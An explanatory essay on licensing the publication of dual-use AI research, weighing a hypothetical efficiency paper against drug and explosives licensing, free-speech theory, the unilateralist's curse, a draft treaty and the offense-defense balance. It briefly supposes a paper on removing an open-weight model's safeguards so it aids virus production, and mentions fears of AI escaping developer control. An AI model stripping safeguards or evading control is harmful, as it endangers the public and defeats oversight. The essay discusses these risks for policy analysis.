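# Licensing and restricting the publication of dual-use AI research

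## What a licence does, and which AI research is in question

Dual-use research produces results that people can use for both beneficial and harmful ends. Governments already license many dual-use goods. For example, a company needs permission to sell a medicine, and a buyer may need permission to own the ingredients of an explosive. Governments mostly leave information unrestricted, with exceptions in fields such as nuclear physics. As AI systems have grown more capable, some researchers have proposed requiring permission to publish certain AI research, and others have answered that such a rule would do more harm than the research.

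Suppose a postdoctoral researcher changes one step in the way language models learn and finds that her small test models reach their usual scores with a third of the computation. If the effect holds for large models, every developer could train a markedly better system for the same money. She has a draft paper, the code and an account on a preprint server, and she must decide whether to post.

She would not need a big laboratory to get this far. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate by Peter Barnett that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips supply. (The H100 is a data-centre processor. Eight of them are more than a hobbyist owns, but a university department could have them.)

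Work like hers is capability-relevant research, meaning that its results help others build more capable AI systems or get more out of existing ones. It is dual use across many applications. Cheaper training can help a hospital build a better diagnostic model just as it can help a criminal group build a better tool for breaking into banks. When she makes her decision, she can only guess at the benefit and the danger, because many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, as Scher reports from people in the industry.

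*Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders can't assume their ideas about AI capabilities are safe to publish just because researchers at the big laboratories have thought about the same questions longer and harder. Cameron D. thinks this assumption fails partly because some questions have so many interlocking pieces and plausible lines of attack that those researchers may not have tried them all. The post makes no recommendation, and Cameron D. allows that the right response may be to do nothing. That seems fair, since the argument gives a reason to doubt that publishing such ideas is always harmless but doesn't establish how often it does harm.

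### Six things she could release

"Posting the result" could mean any of these:

- the idea, in a sentence or two on a forum;
- the paper, with the method, the experiments and enough detail for a competent group to repeat them;
- the code that carries out the method;
- the training data;
- the model weights, which are the file of learned numbers that, with the code to run it, is a working AI model (if anyone may download, run and modify the weights, it is an open-weight model);
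- use of the model through a service, where she keeps the weights on her own machine and answers other people's queries. This is a form of structured access.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, drew up a similar scale with eight grades: mere idea, concept paper, pseudocode, detailed paper, training data, trained model, source code and ready-made product. He argues that each further grade raises the risk of misuse, because outsiders need less skill to rebuild the work when more of it is shared. He also notes that releases within a grade can differ. Code, for example, may or may not include comments or hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

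Hagendorff was thinking largely of finished applications such as fake-video tools and text generators, and the scale works for those. For capability-relevant research, the order can be reversed. A company with ten thousand chips already has training data and engineers who can write the code, so it lacks only the idea, and the postdoc's small weights are of no use to it. Anyone who fears the misuse of a particular model will therefore worry most about the weights, while anyone who fears that many developers will build stronger models will worry about the paper, or even the forum comment.

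The items on the list also overlap. Legal 500's *When Open Science Becomes Prior Art* (2026) explains that under European patent law a public code repository can disclose an algorithm together with its parameter settings, and that a question on a programmers' help site may accidentally disclose a new technique. A rule that covered only papers would miss these disclosures. A researcher also couldn't use copyright to withdraw an idea, because copyright protects a written work but leaves its methods free for anyone to use, as Im (2026) points out in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*. Im discusses a case in which an idea may have spread before publication. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's coding tool in related work,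 raised the concern that his unpublished results had influenced the model. OpenAI denies this. Whether or not this happened, a researcher who drafts a paper with an AI assistant has already shared it with a company before publication.

Use through a service is the only one of the six that the holder can end. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that US laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access this way, though open-weight models are surging in popularity. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. No government could cut off access to model weights already copied onto a hundred thousand hard drives.

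### How states license medicines and explosives

A licence is permission that a person must obtain before acting, so that acting without it is an offence. Medicines need several in sequence. In the United States, the first is approval of the product. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with trials in people, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The approval covers that product with a particular label, which states its uses, doses and warnings.

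The next step is the prescription. If a drug is unsafe to use without supervision, a state-licensed practitioner must decide that it suits the patient. The practitioner may depart from the label, so this step adds a judgement about the individual that trials on groups could not supply. A licensed pharmacist then dispenses the drug. For opioids and other controlled drugs, the pharmacist shares responsibility for the prescription and must refuse to fill one that has no legitimate medical purpose.

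The last control is record-keeping, which is meant to prevent diversion, the passing of a controlled good from an authorised holder to an unauthorised one. Patients need no licence, but manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies that handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, count their stock at least every two years, document transfers of the most tightly controlled drugs on special order forms, and report thefts. An inspector can then subtract what went out from what came in and compare the result with the stock on the shelf.

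Controls on explosives centre on checking the buyer. The European Union's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors covers ordinary chemicals, such as hydrogen peroxide, that can also be used in home-made bombs. Shops may sell hydrogen peroxide to anyone at concentrations up to 12%. Members of the public may buy or possess stronger solutions only with a licence, which each country may choose to offer for concentrations up to 35%. The licensing authority considers whether the applicant has a real need, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Businesses need no licence, but the seller must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep the details for 18 months. Sellers must report suspicious transactions and significant losses within 24 hours. For finished explosives, US law requires licence holders to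 tally each day what enters and leaves each store, and to take a full physical inventory at least once a year.

Approval of a medicine mainly protects the people who take it. Buyers of strong peroxide know what they are buying, so the licence is there to protect other people from a bomb made with it. The two systems overlap, since opioid records also protect people who never held a prescription. Because they mainly protect different people, they rely on different evidence. Trials can show in advance whether a drug harms its users, who have every reason to report a bad effect. No trial can show what a buyer intends to do, and a buyer with bad intentions has every reason to lie, so explosives law relies on identity papers, stated purposes and stock counts.

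Any harm from a paper on efficient training would come from what a reader builds with it, and would fall on other people. A licence for such papers would therefore have the same purpose as an explosives licence, which is to protect third parties, although the public debate has mostly compared AI to medicines. Kevin Hassett, then the White House's top economic adviser, suggested in May that new AI models should be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the danger he had in mind was attacks on business and government networks, which would also harm third parties.

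### Licences and their neighbours

Certification is one of several other arrangements that look like licences. It is an official mark of quality or competence that informs people without restricting those who lack it. An American doctor needs a licence to practise at all. Board certification, which the law does not require, shows patients that the doctor has also met a specialist standard.

Registration means telling an authority what one does, without having to wait for approval. The Drug Enforcement Administration's "registration" is actually a licence, because the agency can refuse it. China currently offers a clearer example of registration. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce published 40 draft additions to the country's list of export-controlled technologies, many of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright prohibitions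 and 26 technologies that would need an export licence. While the ministry takes comments, exporters must register exports of any of the 40 beforehand. ChinaTalk interprets this interim requirement as a way for Beijing to gather data before it decides what to license.

Under classification, the state declares information secret, and anyone who holds it may share it only with people who have clearance. The US Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons designs classified by default, so a physicist could in principle write down something secret without ever having applied for anything.

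Voluntary withholding involves no law. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Anthropic has limited its model Mythos to a set of trusted partners since April 2026. According to the company, Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. A company can end such a restriction whenever it wants, and its competitors don't have to follow it.

Current US policy on AI models does not fit neatly among these. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this the order's most important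 clause. In the same month the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, voluntary "in name only".

By the definition above, the scheme alone is not a licence, but the threat of an export ban behind it comes close to making it one. It would be an odd licence, though. An applicant for a peroxide licence knows what the authority will look at, but the Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October.

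A licence for publication could attach to the author, the work or the reader. A licence for authors would let only approved people or organisations publish in a field, much as only pharmacists may dispense medicines. A licence for works would require pre-publication review, in which an authority or committee examines each paper before it may appear, so the postdoc would have to submit her draft and wait. A licence for readers would let her write what she likes, but only people who had passed a check could obtain it. Scher discusses a mixed system, in which reviewers would examine only the works of organisations and researchers whom the authorities consider high-risk. Whether a lone postdoc counts would depend on her expertise and resources. Governments have already tried restricting who may use a model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal ban in June on foreigners using Claude Fable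 5.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI research has sped up, and American politics has shifted. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that as of October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity. The post also cites sceptics, who object that Anthropic redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing has grown even faster. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill requiring companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and reckless breaches of some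 provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Both versions remain in committee. But the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

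Most of this concerns models. The people who propose restricting research as well want a long halt to AI progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research if they wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months. Scher explains that if only chips were controlled, better algorithms and data would keep progress going.

There are three competing views on how to handle a result like the postdoc's. The first is that the state should license the publication of capability-relevant research, as it licenses dangerous goods, and that she should need permission to post. The second is that publication should stay open, because people are better served by correct information they can check and judge for themselves. The third is that restrictions should apply to files and users, above all to the weights of powerful models and access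 to them, and that she should be free to publish the paper.

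## The case for licensing publication as dangerous goods are licensed

A careful defence of the view that the postdoc should need permission comes from biology. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, argue that governments may censor some work in the life sciences, such as a method for making a dangerous virus. People who want to restrict AI research make similar claims about a different danger. Put together, the argument goes like this:

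1. Publishing some research results carries a real risk of catastrophe.
2. Scientific freedom matters, but it doesn't outweigh every possible catastrophe.
3. People can let the state restrict such results without giving up their right to judge ideas for themselves.
4. If researchers decide alone, some of them will publish such results anyway, and nobody can take a result back once it is out.
5. Some capability-relevant AI research is dangerous in this way.
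6. So the state may require permission before anyone publishes that research.

To support the first two premises, Evans and colleagues imagine a laboratory that finds an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Smallpox killed three times as many people in the twentieth century as war did. Anyone who thinks the laboratory should be free to publish must believe that scientific freedom outweighs any harm, a view they find implausibly extreme. They suggest sharing the method only with people who need it to develop protection.

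Such secrecy can be temporary. In 2014, researchers reported what looked like a new strain of botulinum toxin, the most lethal toxin known, that no antitoxin could neutralize. They agreed to withhold its genetic sequence, which was published in 2015 after they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

### Why banning a recipe differs from banning a pamphlet

The third premise comes from a 1972 article in which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon considered a law against spreading instructions for making weapons from household materials. (Evans and colleagues retell the example with explosives.) Most people would accept such a law, even if they care a great deal about free speech. But they can't defend it merely by saying that the instructions lead to violence, because a revolutionary pamphlet may do so too, and protecting radical political speech is one of the main purposes of free speech.

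Scanlon answered that the pamphlet leads to violence by persuading readers that violence is justified, while the instructions do so by giving a new ability to someone who may already want to hurt people. He concluded that a government may not justify restricting speech on the grounds that it will give people false beliefs or convince them that a harmful act is worth doing. Under this principle, the government may still consider other harms, including those that come from giving people the means to commit a crime.

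The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that the theory requires the state to justify its decisions with reasons that respect citizens' autonomy. People can let the government suppress bomb recipes without handing over their own judgement, as they would if they let it decide which political arguments they may hear.

The line between giving reasons and giving means is not perfectly clear. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare ask whether someone who advised a gang of bank robbers is really less responsible for the robbery than the getaway driver.

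Evans and colleagues apply Scanlon's reasoning to science. They write that laws against bomb-making instructions are "more like restrictions on dangerous goods" than like ideological censorship, and they think the same is true of restrictions on technical data that could help someone start a pandemic. They call the argument contractualist because it depends on which restrictions people could reasonably refuse to accept as part of a fair system of rights. Under this test, a regulator may cite only dangers that all reasonable people recognise as serious, whatever their politics. Evans and colleagues say this rules out cases like the 2003 attempt by officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency to suppress data on climate change.

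They think this limit would reassure researchers. If a regulator could censor any work whose expected harms seemed to outweigh its expected benefits, scientists would avoid every topic that an official might dislike. Under the contractualist test, most would know that their work was safe from interference.

In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls the appeal to autonomy that founded his 1972 theory a mistake because it protected too much. If adults are always responsible for their own beliefs, a government can't count false beliefs as a harm, which makes it hard to justify banning false advertising. His later theory starts from the interests speakers have in reaching an audience, audiences have in getting information and opinions, and everyone has in living among people who have both. He then asks whether a particular government power would threaten those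 interests.

After this change, Scanlon still holds that a government may not justify censoring speech about how citizens should govern themselves by arguing that the speech will mislead them. His reason is now that such a power would clearly threaten people's interest in making up their own minds.

Evans and colleagues note that they rely on Scanlon's 1972 principle, which he no longer holds. The change hardly matters for bomb recipes, which few people have a strong interest in reading, but it matters more for research. The 1972 principle gives no special protection to a paper that supplies the means to do harm. Under the later theory, readers' interests count from the start, and Scanlon names science among the subjects on which people have an interest in information. An advocate of licensing would therefore have to show either that the licensing power doesn't threaten that interest or that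 the danger is great enough to justify the loss.

### Why one cautious researcher is not enough

Even if the state is entitled to restrict a result, it could leave the decision to scientists and trust them to be careful. Evans and colleagues give two reasons why this will sometimes fail. First, scientists may be poor judges of security risks, some of which only classified information would reveal. Second, researchers and journals both gain from publishing.

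Advocates of licensing cite a case from 2005, when a US advisory board voted unanimously that the journal *Science* should publish a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. The case shows that the decision was the editor's, but it isn't an example of a journal releasing something the experts thought too dangerous, because the board and the editor agreed.

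There is also a statistical reason for licensing, which applies even when everyone is well informed and means well. When any member of a group can act alone, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic member decides to act, even if all the others think it a bad idea. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article.

Suppose that ten groups hold the same harmful result, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

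1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

or about 65%. If a single decider with the same error rate controlled the result, the chance would be 10%.

Independence here means that one group's mistake doesn't make another group's mistake more likely. Real research groups read the same papers and often share the same blind spots. If all ten always made their mistakes together, the risk would fall to 10%, the same as for a single group. The real risk is probably between these two cases. For instance, if half of each group's 10% error rate came from a misunderstanding shared by all ten, and the rest from its own errors, the chance of publication would be about 45%.

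The example also assumes that the result is harmful, which nobody would know beforehand. A single decider can also mistakenly block a good result. If it does so for 10% of good results, those stay hidden, whereas ten independent groups with the same error rate would almost never all withhold a good result. If one result in a hundred is harmful, the single decider does better overall only if releasing a harmful result does more than about 18 times as much harm as blocking a good one. People who fear a pandemic or human extinction will think it easily does, but those who expect a bad release to cause a little more online fraud may not.

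The curse is a reason for researchers to decide together, but it also does not show that the state should decide for them. If the ten groups voted, and published only when at least six were in favour, independent errors of 10% would let a harmful result through about once in 7,000 cases, far less often than with a single decider. Shared blind spots would make the vote less reliable. A licence is one way to make researchers decide together, and its advantage is that it also binds the groups that would refuse to vote.

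### Who could decide

In 2007, Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid set out a range of options for who should make decisions about dual-use biology: the individual scientist, the scientist's university or company, institutions and the government together, an independent authority, or the government alone. Licensing requires someone with the legal power to refuse a licence, so the first two options can't support it. Evans and colleagues, including Selgelid, want a regulator insulated from short-term electoral pressure, which is closest to the independent authority option.

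AI companies have mostly stayed near the scientists' end. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues cite a 2023 statement by Anthropic that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it wanted to avoid speeding up progress. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

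Wasil and colleagues recommend that each company set up a review board, with members from its safety and security teams, to consider the risk of catastrophe before the company releases papers or models. They argue that caution has an advantage, since a company can publish next year what it withholds today but can't withdraw what it has published. But withholding research can also do permanent harm. If a withheld method would have helped a hospital save patients, releasing it a year later does nothing for those who died in the meantime. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy has drawbacks, including that outside researchers can't look for flaws in work they haven't seen.

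They also apply the unilateralist's curse to using research as well as publishing it. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to scale up and deploy whatever the careful groups publish.

Conjecture works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and has published its internal rules for sharing research. Every project is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and a private one may be shared with named groups. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret, so the postdoc's work would have been secret before she ran her first experiment. The rules cover code and techniques that train networks faster. They also forbid staff to reveal the company's interest in a technique that others have already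 published, because this might draw attention to the technique. A private project can become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

Conjecture explains its need-to-know rule with a calculation much like the one behind the unilateralist's curse. If 30 people know a secret and each has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. The same calculation is an argument against any licensing system that would show unpublished results to many reviewers.

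Some alignment researchers would go further than Conjecture and share almost no ideas about AI outside a circle of trusted colleagues. They point out that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, so a new idea will probably do more to make AI powerful. Others in the field answer that people can't think well about a hard problem in such secrecy, and that an idea is worth little until experiments have shown that it works, because researchers already have more ideas than they can test.

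### A treaty that would ban publication

Voluntary rules don't bind a group that never adopts them. In the example with ten groups, nine could follow Conjecture's policy perfectly and the tenth could still publish. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore propose a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this, perhaps for decades. It would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research:

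- ways of training general-purpose AI that would make it significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the computation it needs;
- ways of training AI outside monitored facilities or of getting around the limits on computation;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. An international office would classify everything on the list as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the office for review. Nobody could do prohibited research, and paragraph 4 would also forbid helping with it or sharing it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

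Someone who wants to buy strong peroxide can apply for a licence, but if the office prohibited the postdoc's line of work, she could only ask it to clarify or change its categories. Article VIII is therefore closer to a system of classified information than to a licensing system. The rules for controlled research are closer to pre-publication review, because the office would see the work.

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it in this case with figures on how fast AI methods improve. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run would therefore get weaker every year unless research stopped. After five years at that rate, a permitted run would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. Progress can also come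 in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of seven, or about two years of ordinary progress.

The postdoc's method cuts the computation needed for training to a third, which would amount to a year of average progress in one paper. The draft treaty would leave clusters of fewer than 16 H100 chips unmonitored, partly because even 16 would take about two years to reach the limit. With her method, someone could train an equally capable model on 16 chips in about eight months.

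On this account, an efficiency paper could do harm fairly directly, without anyone misusing it, because publishing it weakens a limit that is supposed to protect everyone. But the account only works if the limit exists and is a good idea. Scher and colleagues explain what governments would have to do if they wanted to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their argument gives a reader who doesn't want a halt no reason to stop the postdoc from publishing.

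### How far a training method is from harm

The fifth premise, that some AI research is dangerous in the same way as weapon instructions, is the weakest. Someone who wants to hurt people only has to follow weapon instructions, but five things must happen before the postdoc's paper hurts anyone. Her method must work on large models, which many promising methods don't. A developer must use it to train a better model. That model must be capable of serious harm, someone must misuse it or lose control of it, and the available defences must fail. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, about 3% of such papers would lead to harm. Nobody knows the real chances, so a licensing office would have to guess all five.

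A government could instead act at any of these steps, for example by controlling the chips or the finished model. Scher and colleagues would reply that chip controls get weaker as methods improve. This is a good reply if the aim is to halt AI progress for decades, but much less persuasive if the aim is to prevent particular crimes.

A defender of licensing could argue that even a small chance of human extinction is too much. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had presented work at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. But the respondents were judging the development of AI as a whole, not how much one paper adds to the danger.

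Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm is also the kind of reasoning Evans and colleagues wanted their contractualist test to avoid. Restricting bomb recipes easily passes that test, but restricting research on more efficient training doesn't, at least for now, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, as Scher and colleagues themselves note.

The type of danger is different too. Evans and colleagues justify restrictions on information that helps people who intend indiscriminate killing. Scher and colleagues most fear an AI system that escapes its developers' control, which could happen without anyone intending harm. One could extend the contractualist argument to cover accidents, because people can accept rules against dangerous accidents, as they can rules against bombs, without giving up their own judgement. But they would first have to agree that the danger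 is serious.

Almost nobody loses anything when a bomb recipe disappears, but a cheaper way to train models would help nearly everyone who trains one. Article VIII's exemption for medical research wouldn't cover the postdoc's paper, because her method is general, even though hospitals would lose it too. Strong peroxide also has innocent uses, and members of the public still need a licence to buy it, but shops can sell a weaker solution to people who don't need more. A training method has no weaker version that would help hospitals and be useless to everyone else.

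Evans and colleagues also meant their proposal to cover only a limited class of projects in the life sciences, and said it would not restrict an entire discipline. Scher and colleagues hope to do little damage outside AI, but expect that restrictions within it may have to be fairly broad. The arguments about smallpox and bombs support narrow restrictions much better than broad ones.

Some AI research resembles a weapon recipe. Suppose a particular open-weight model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus once its safeguards were removed, and a paper gave working instructions for removing them. A malicious reader could download the model and follow the instructions the same day, and the instructions would have few other uses. The case for requiring permission to publish that paper is almost as strong as the case for banning Scanlon's weapon instructions.

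## The case for open publication

Someone who would ban weapon recipes can still object to an office that decides which AI papers may be published. Opponents of such an office make four main arguments: similar offices have a bad history, science needs outsiders to find its mistakes, publication helps people who build defences, and secrecy leaves a few people in control of powerful technology.

### Licensing the press

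In June 1643 the English Parliament banned the printing of any book, pamphlet or paper that an official licenser had not approved. Parliament complained in its *Order Of The Long Parliament For The Regulating Of Printing* that unlicensed papers were defaming religion and government. That year, according to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*, church authorities kept the poet John Milton from getting a licence for an essay defending divorce. He responded in 1644 with an unlicensed pamphlet against licensing.

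Milton, in *Areopagitica*, traced the practice to the Council of Trent and the Spanish Inquisition. Athens and Rome had burned books and punished authors for blasphemy and libel, he wrote, but they hadn't made writers ask permission first. (Lawyers now call a rule that stops speech in advance a prior restraint.)

Milton admitted that licensing could be a good practice despite its bad origin, so he also gave practical reasons against it. He argued that a licenser needs to be unusually learned, but no such person would want to spend his days reading manuscripts he hadn't chosen. The job would go to people who were "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". Even a wise licenser would approve only what most people already believed. An author who thought of an improvement while the book was in press would have to go back for permission, perhaps a dozen times. Milton also suspected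 that booksellers with old monopolies had pushed for the order to protect their trade.

These complaints apply to AI papers with little change. The people best able to judge the postdoc's draft would probably rather do their own research, authors often revise papers after posting them, and a large company could gain from a rule that slowed newcomers.

John Stuart Mill objected to the power to suppress opinions, however well officials use it. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that anyone who silences an opinion as false assumes that he can't be mistaken. He sees the same problem when a censor suppresses only harmful opinions, because whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, which people can settle only by hearing both sides. If an AI licensing office decided that a method was dangerous and kept the paper secret, outsiders who disagreed couldn't read the paper to make their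 case.

But Milton and Mill were mainly defending opinions. The authorities feared that people who read a tract on divorce would come to agree with it. The worry about the postdoc's paper is that it will help readers train better models, not that it will persuade them. Scanlon distinguishes between giving people reasons and giving them means, and her paper, unlike the tract, gives them means.

Neither Milton nor Mill opposed every control. Milton approved of an earlier order that made printers register their names, wanted the state to burn mischievous books after they came out, and would not have tolerated Catholicism. Mill accepted licences for people who sell alcohol to drink on the premises, as long as the state used them to keep order and not to make drink scarce. In the learned professions, he would have let the state examine people and certify what they knew, but he thought that letting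 it exclude anyone for lack of qualifications would give governments "too dangerous a power". By that standard, the state could certify AI researchers but couldn't require them to hold a licence before they publish.

Distinguishing opinions from technical instructions answers much of Mill's argument but less of Milton's, because officials who license technical papers can be as timid, overworked or friendly to established companies as officials who license pamphlets. Licensing may also be hard to end. Milton failed to persuade Parliament, and licensing didn't finally lapse until 1694, according to Wikisource's *The Harvard Classics Vol. 3*.

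### How publication exposes mistakes

Mill thought that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. He argued that people are entitled to rely on a belief when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has succeeded. Someone licensed to read secret research would therefore have less reason to trust it than if it had been published.

The postdoc's claim rests on experiments with small models. She may have compared her method with a badly tuned version of the old one, or made an error in her code. Suppose each outside group that examines the work has a 5% chance of finding such a mistake. If ten licensed groups examine it, the chance that at least one finds the mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a hundred groups, it is over 99%. The arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse therefore also supports openness, though shared blind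 spots weaken the argument here too.

The licensing office would also lose information, because it would have to judge how dangerous a method was before anyone outside the laboratory that developed it had found out whether it worked.

Outside testing may also be getting more valuable. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the money and equipment needed for testing to become the bottleneck as AI systems make new scientific ideas almost free. They have mainly physical experiments and clinical trials in mind, but training a large model to see whether a method scales is also expensive, and publication lets many groups share that cost.

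Secret research gets checked too, as defenders of licensing can point out. A big company has plenty of researchers who can test one another's work, and if a training method doesn't scale, the company will find out when it pays for a large training run. But these checks are less reliable for finding out why a method works, or whether the resulting model has a new fault that the company didn't look for. Mill similarly wrote that experience alone doesn't correct people's errors, because they need discussion to interpret it.

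A better objection is that some mistakes should stay uncorrected. If a published method for making a virus contains an error, the public is safer when nobody fixes it. So the case for open checking is strong when many people need to rely on a result for good purposes, but it becomes a case against open checking when the people most likely to rely on the result are attackers. Hospitals and universities would rely on the postdoc's method, so they would benefit if someone found her mistake.

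### Whether publication helps defenders

People who find flaws in software usually publish them after giving the maker time to write a patch. They distrust "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to notice a weakness. AI researchers adopted this thinking during an argument about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of the model's larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It then released the model in stages, which it called an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

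Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could prepare defences. Two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

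Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount this episode and ask whether what holds for software flaws also holds for AI research. They list the factors that determine whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more. Two examples can illustrate these factors. One is a flaw in a popular web server that lets anyone read customers' passwords. The other is a method for cloning a person's voice, which criminals have already used to impersonate a chief executive by phone.

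Attackers might get the knowledge without publication by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Software has a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so criminals may already know about the web server flaw. Far fewer could have invented the voice method. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers shouldn't excuse publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible question for a profession setting its own norms, but it helps a single government less, because a national licence wouldn't stop researchers in other countries from publishing.

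Attackers must also be able to use what they read. If someone publishes working attack code for the web server, a beginner can run it. Using a voice-cloning paper published without code or weights takes much more skill. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to have found it. Who these people are depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight mainly helps strong groups, code helps weaker ones, and weights help those who can't afford the training.

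Defenders may not need the publication either. A server can have many hidden flaws, so defenders benefit from learning where one is, but banks hardly need a paper to learn that criminals might misuse cloned voices. A large technology company's own researchers may well have reached the same insight before it was published.

Learning something new helps defenders only if a remedy exists and enough people are working to find it. Programmers can often patch a server within weeks and remove the flaw completely. Artificial speech exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful and ingrained to eliminate. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor phone calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real callers. Attackers can also learn to evade detectors. Grover's developers found that the fake articles their detector missed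 were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained it on many new examples.

The remedy then has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can install a patch at once, and many programs update themselves. Changing how every office in the world confirms a caller's identity would be slow and expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Locksmiths accused the researcher, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible.

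Nearly every factor seems to favor publishing the server flaw, at least once the maker has had time to write a patch, while most seem to weigh against publishing the voice method. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. AI systems can take the place of people, so the weak point is often an ordinary social habit, which is harder to change than code.

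Openness does not always help defenders, but models such as Anthropic's Mythos can now attack software directly, and Shevlane and Dafoe consider software flaws the easiest kind to repair. A paper on finding such flaws with AI might therefore help defenders more than attackers, provided that programmers can install patches as fast as the models find new flaws.

It is harder to tell whether the postdoc's method would help attackers or defenders more. It would most help companies and governments that have plenty of chips but hadn't thought of the idea. Defenders could use it to train better detectors, and attackers to train better tools for fraud. Cheaper training isn't a flaw that anyone could patch. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out every benefit of publication except security, so even if her paper helped attackers somewhat more than defenders, the gains to medicine and science could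 still make it worth publishing.

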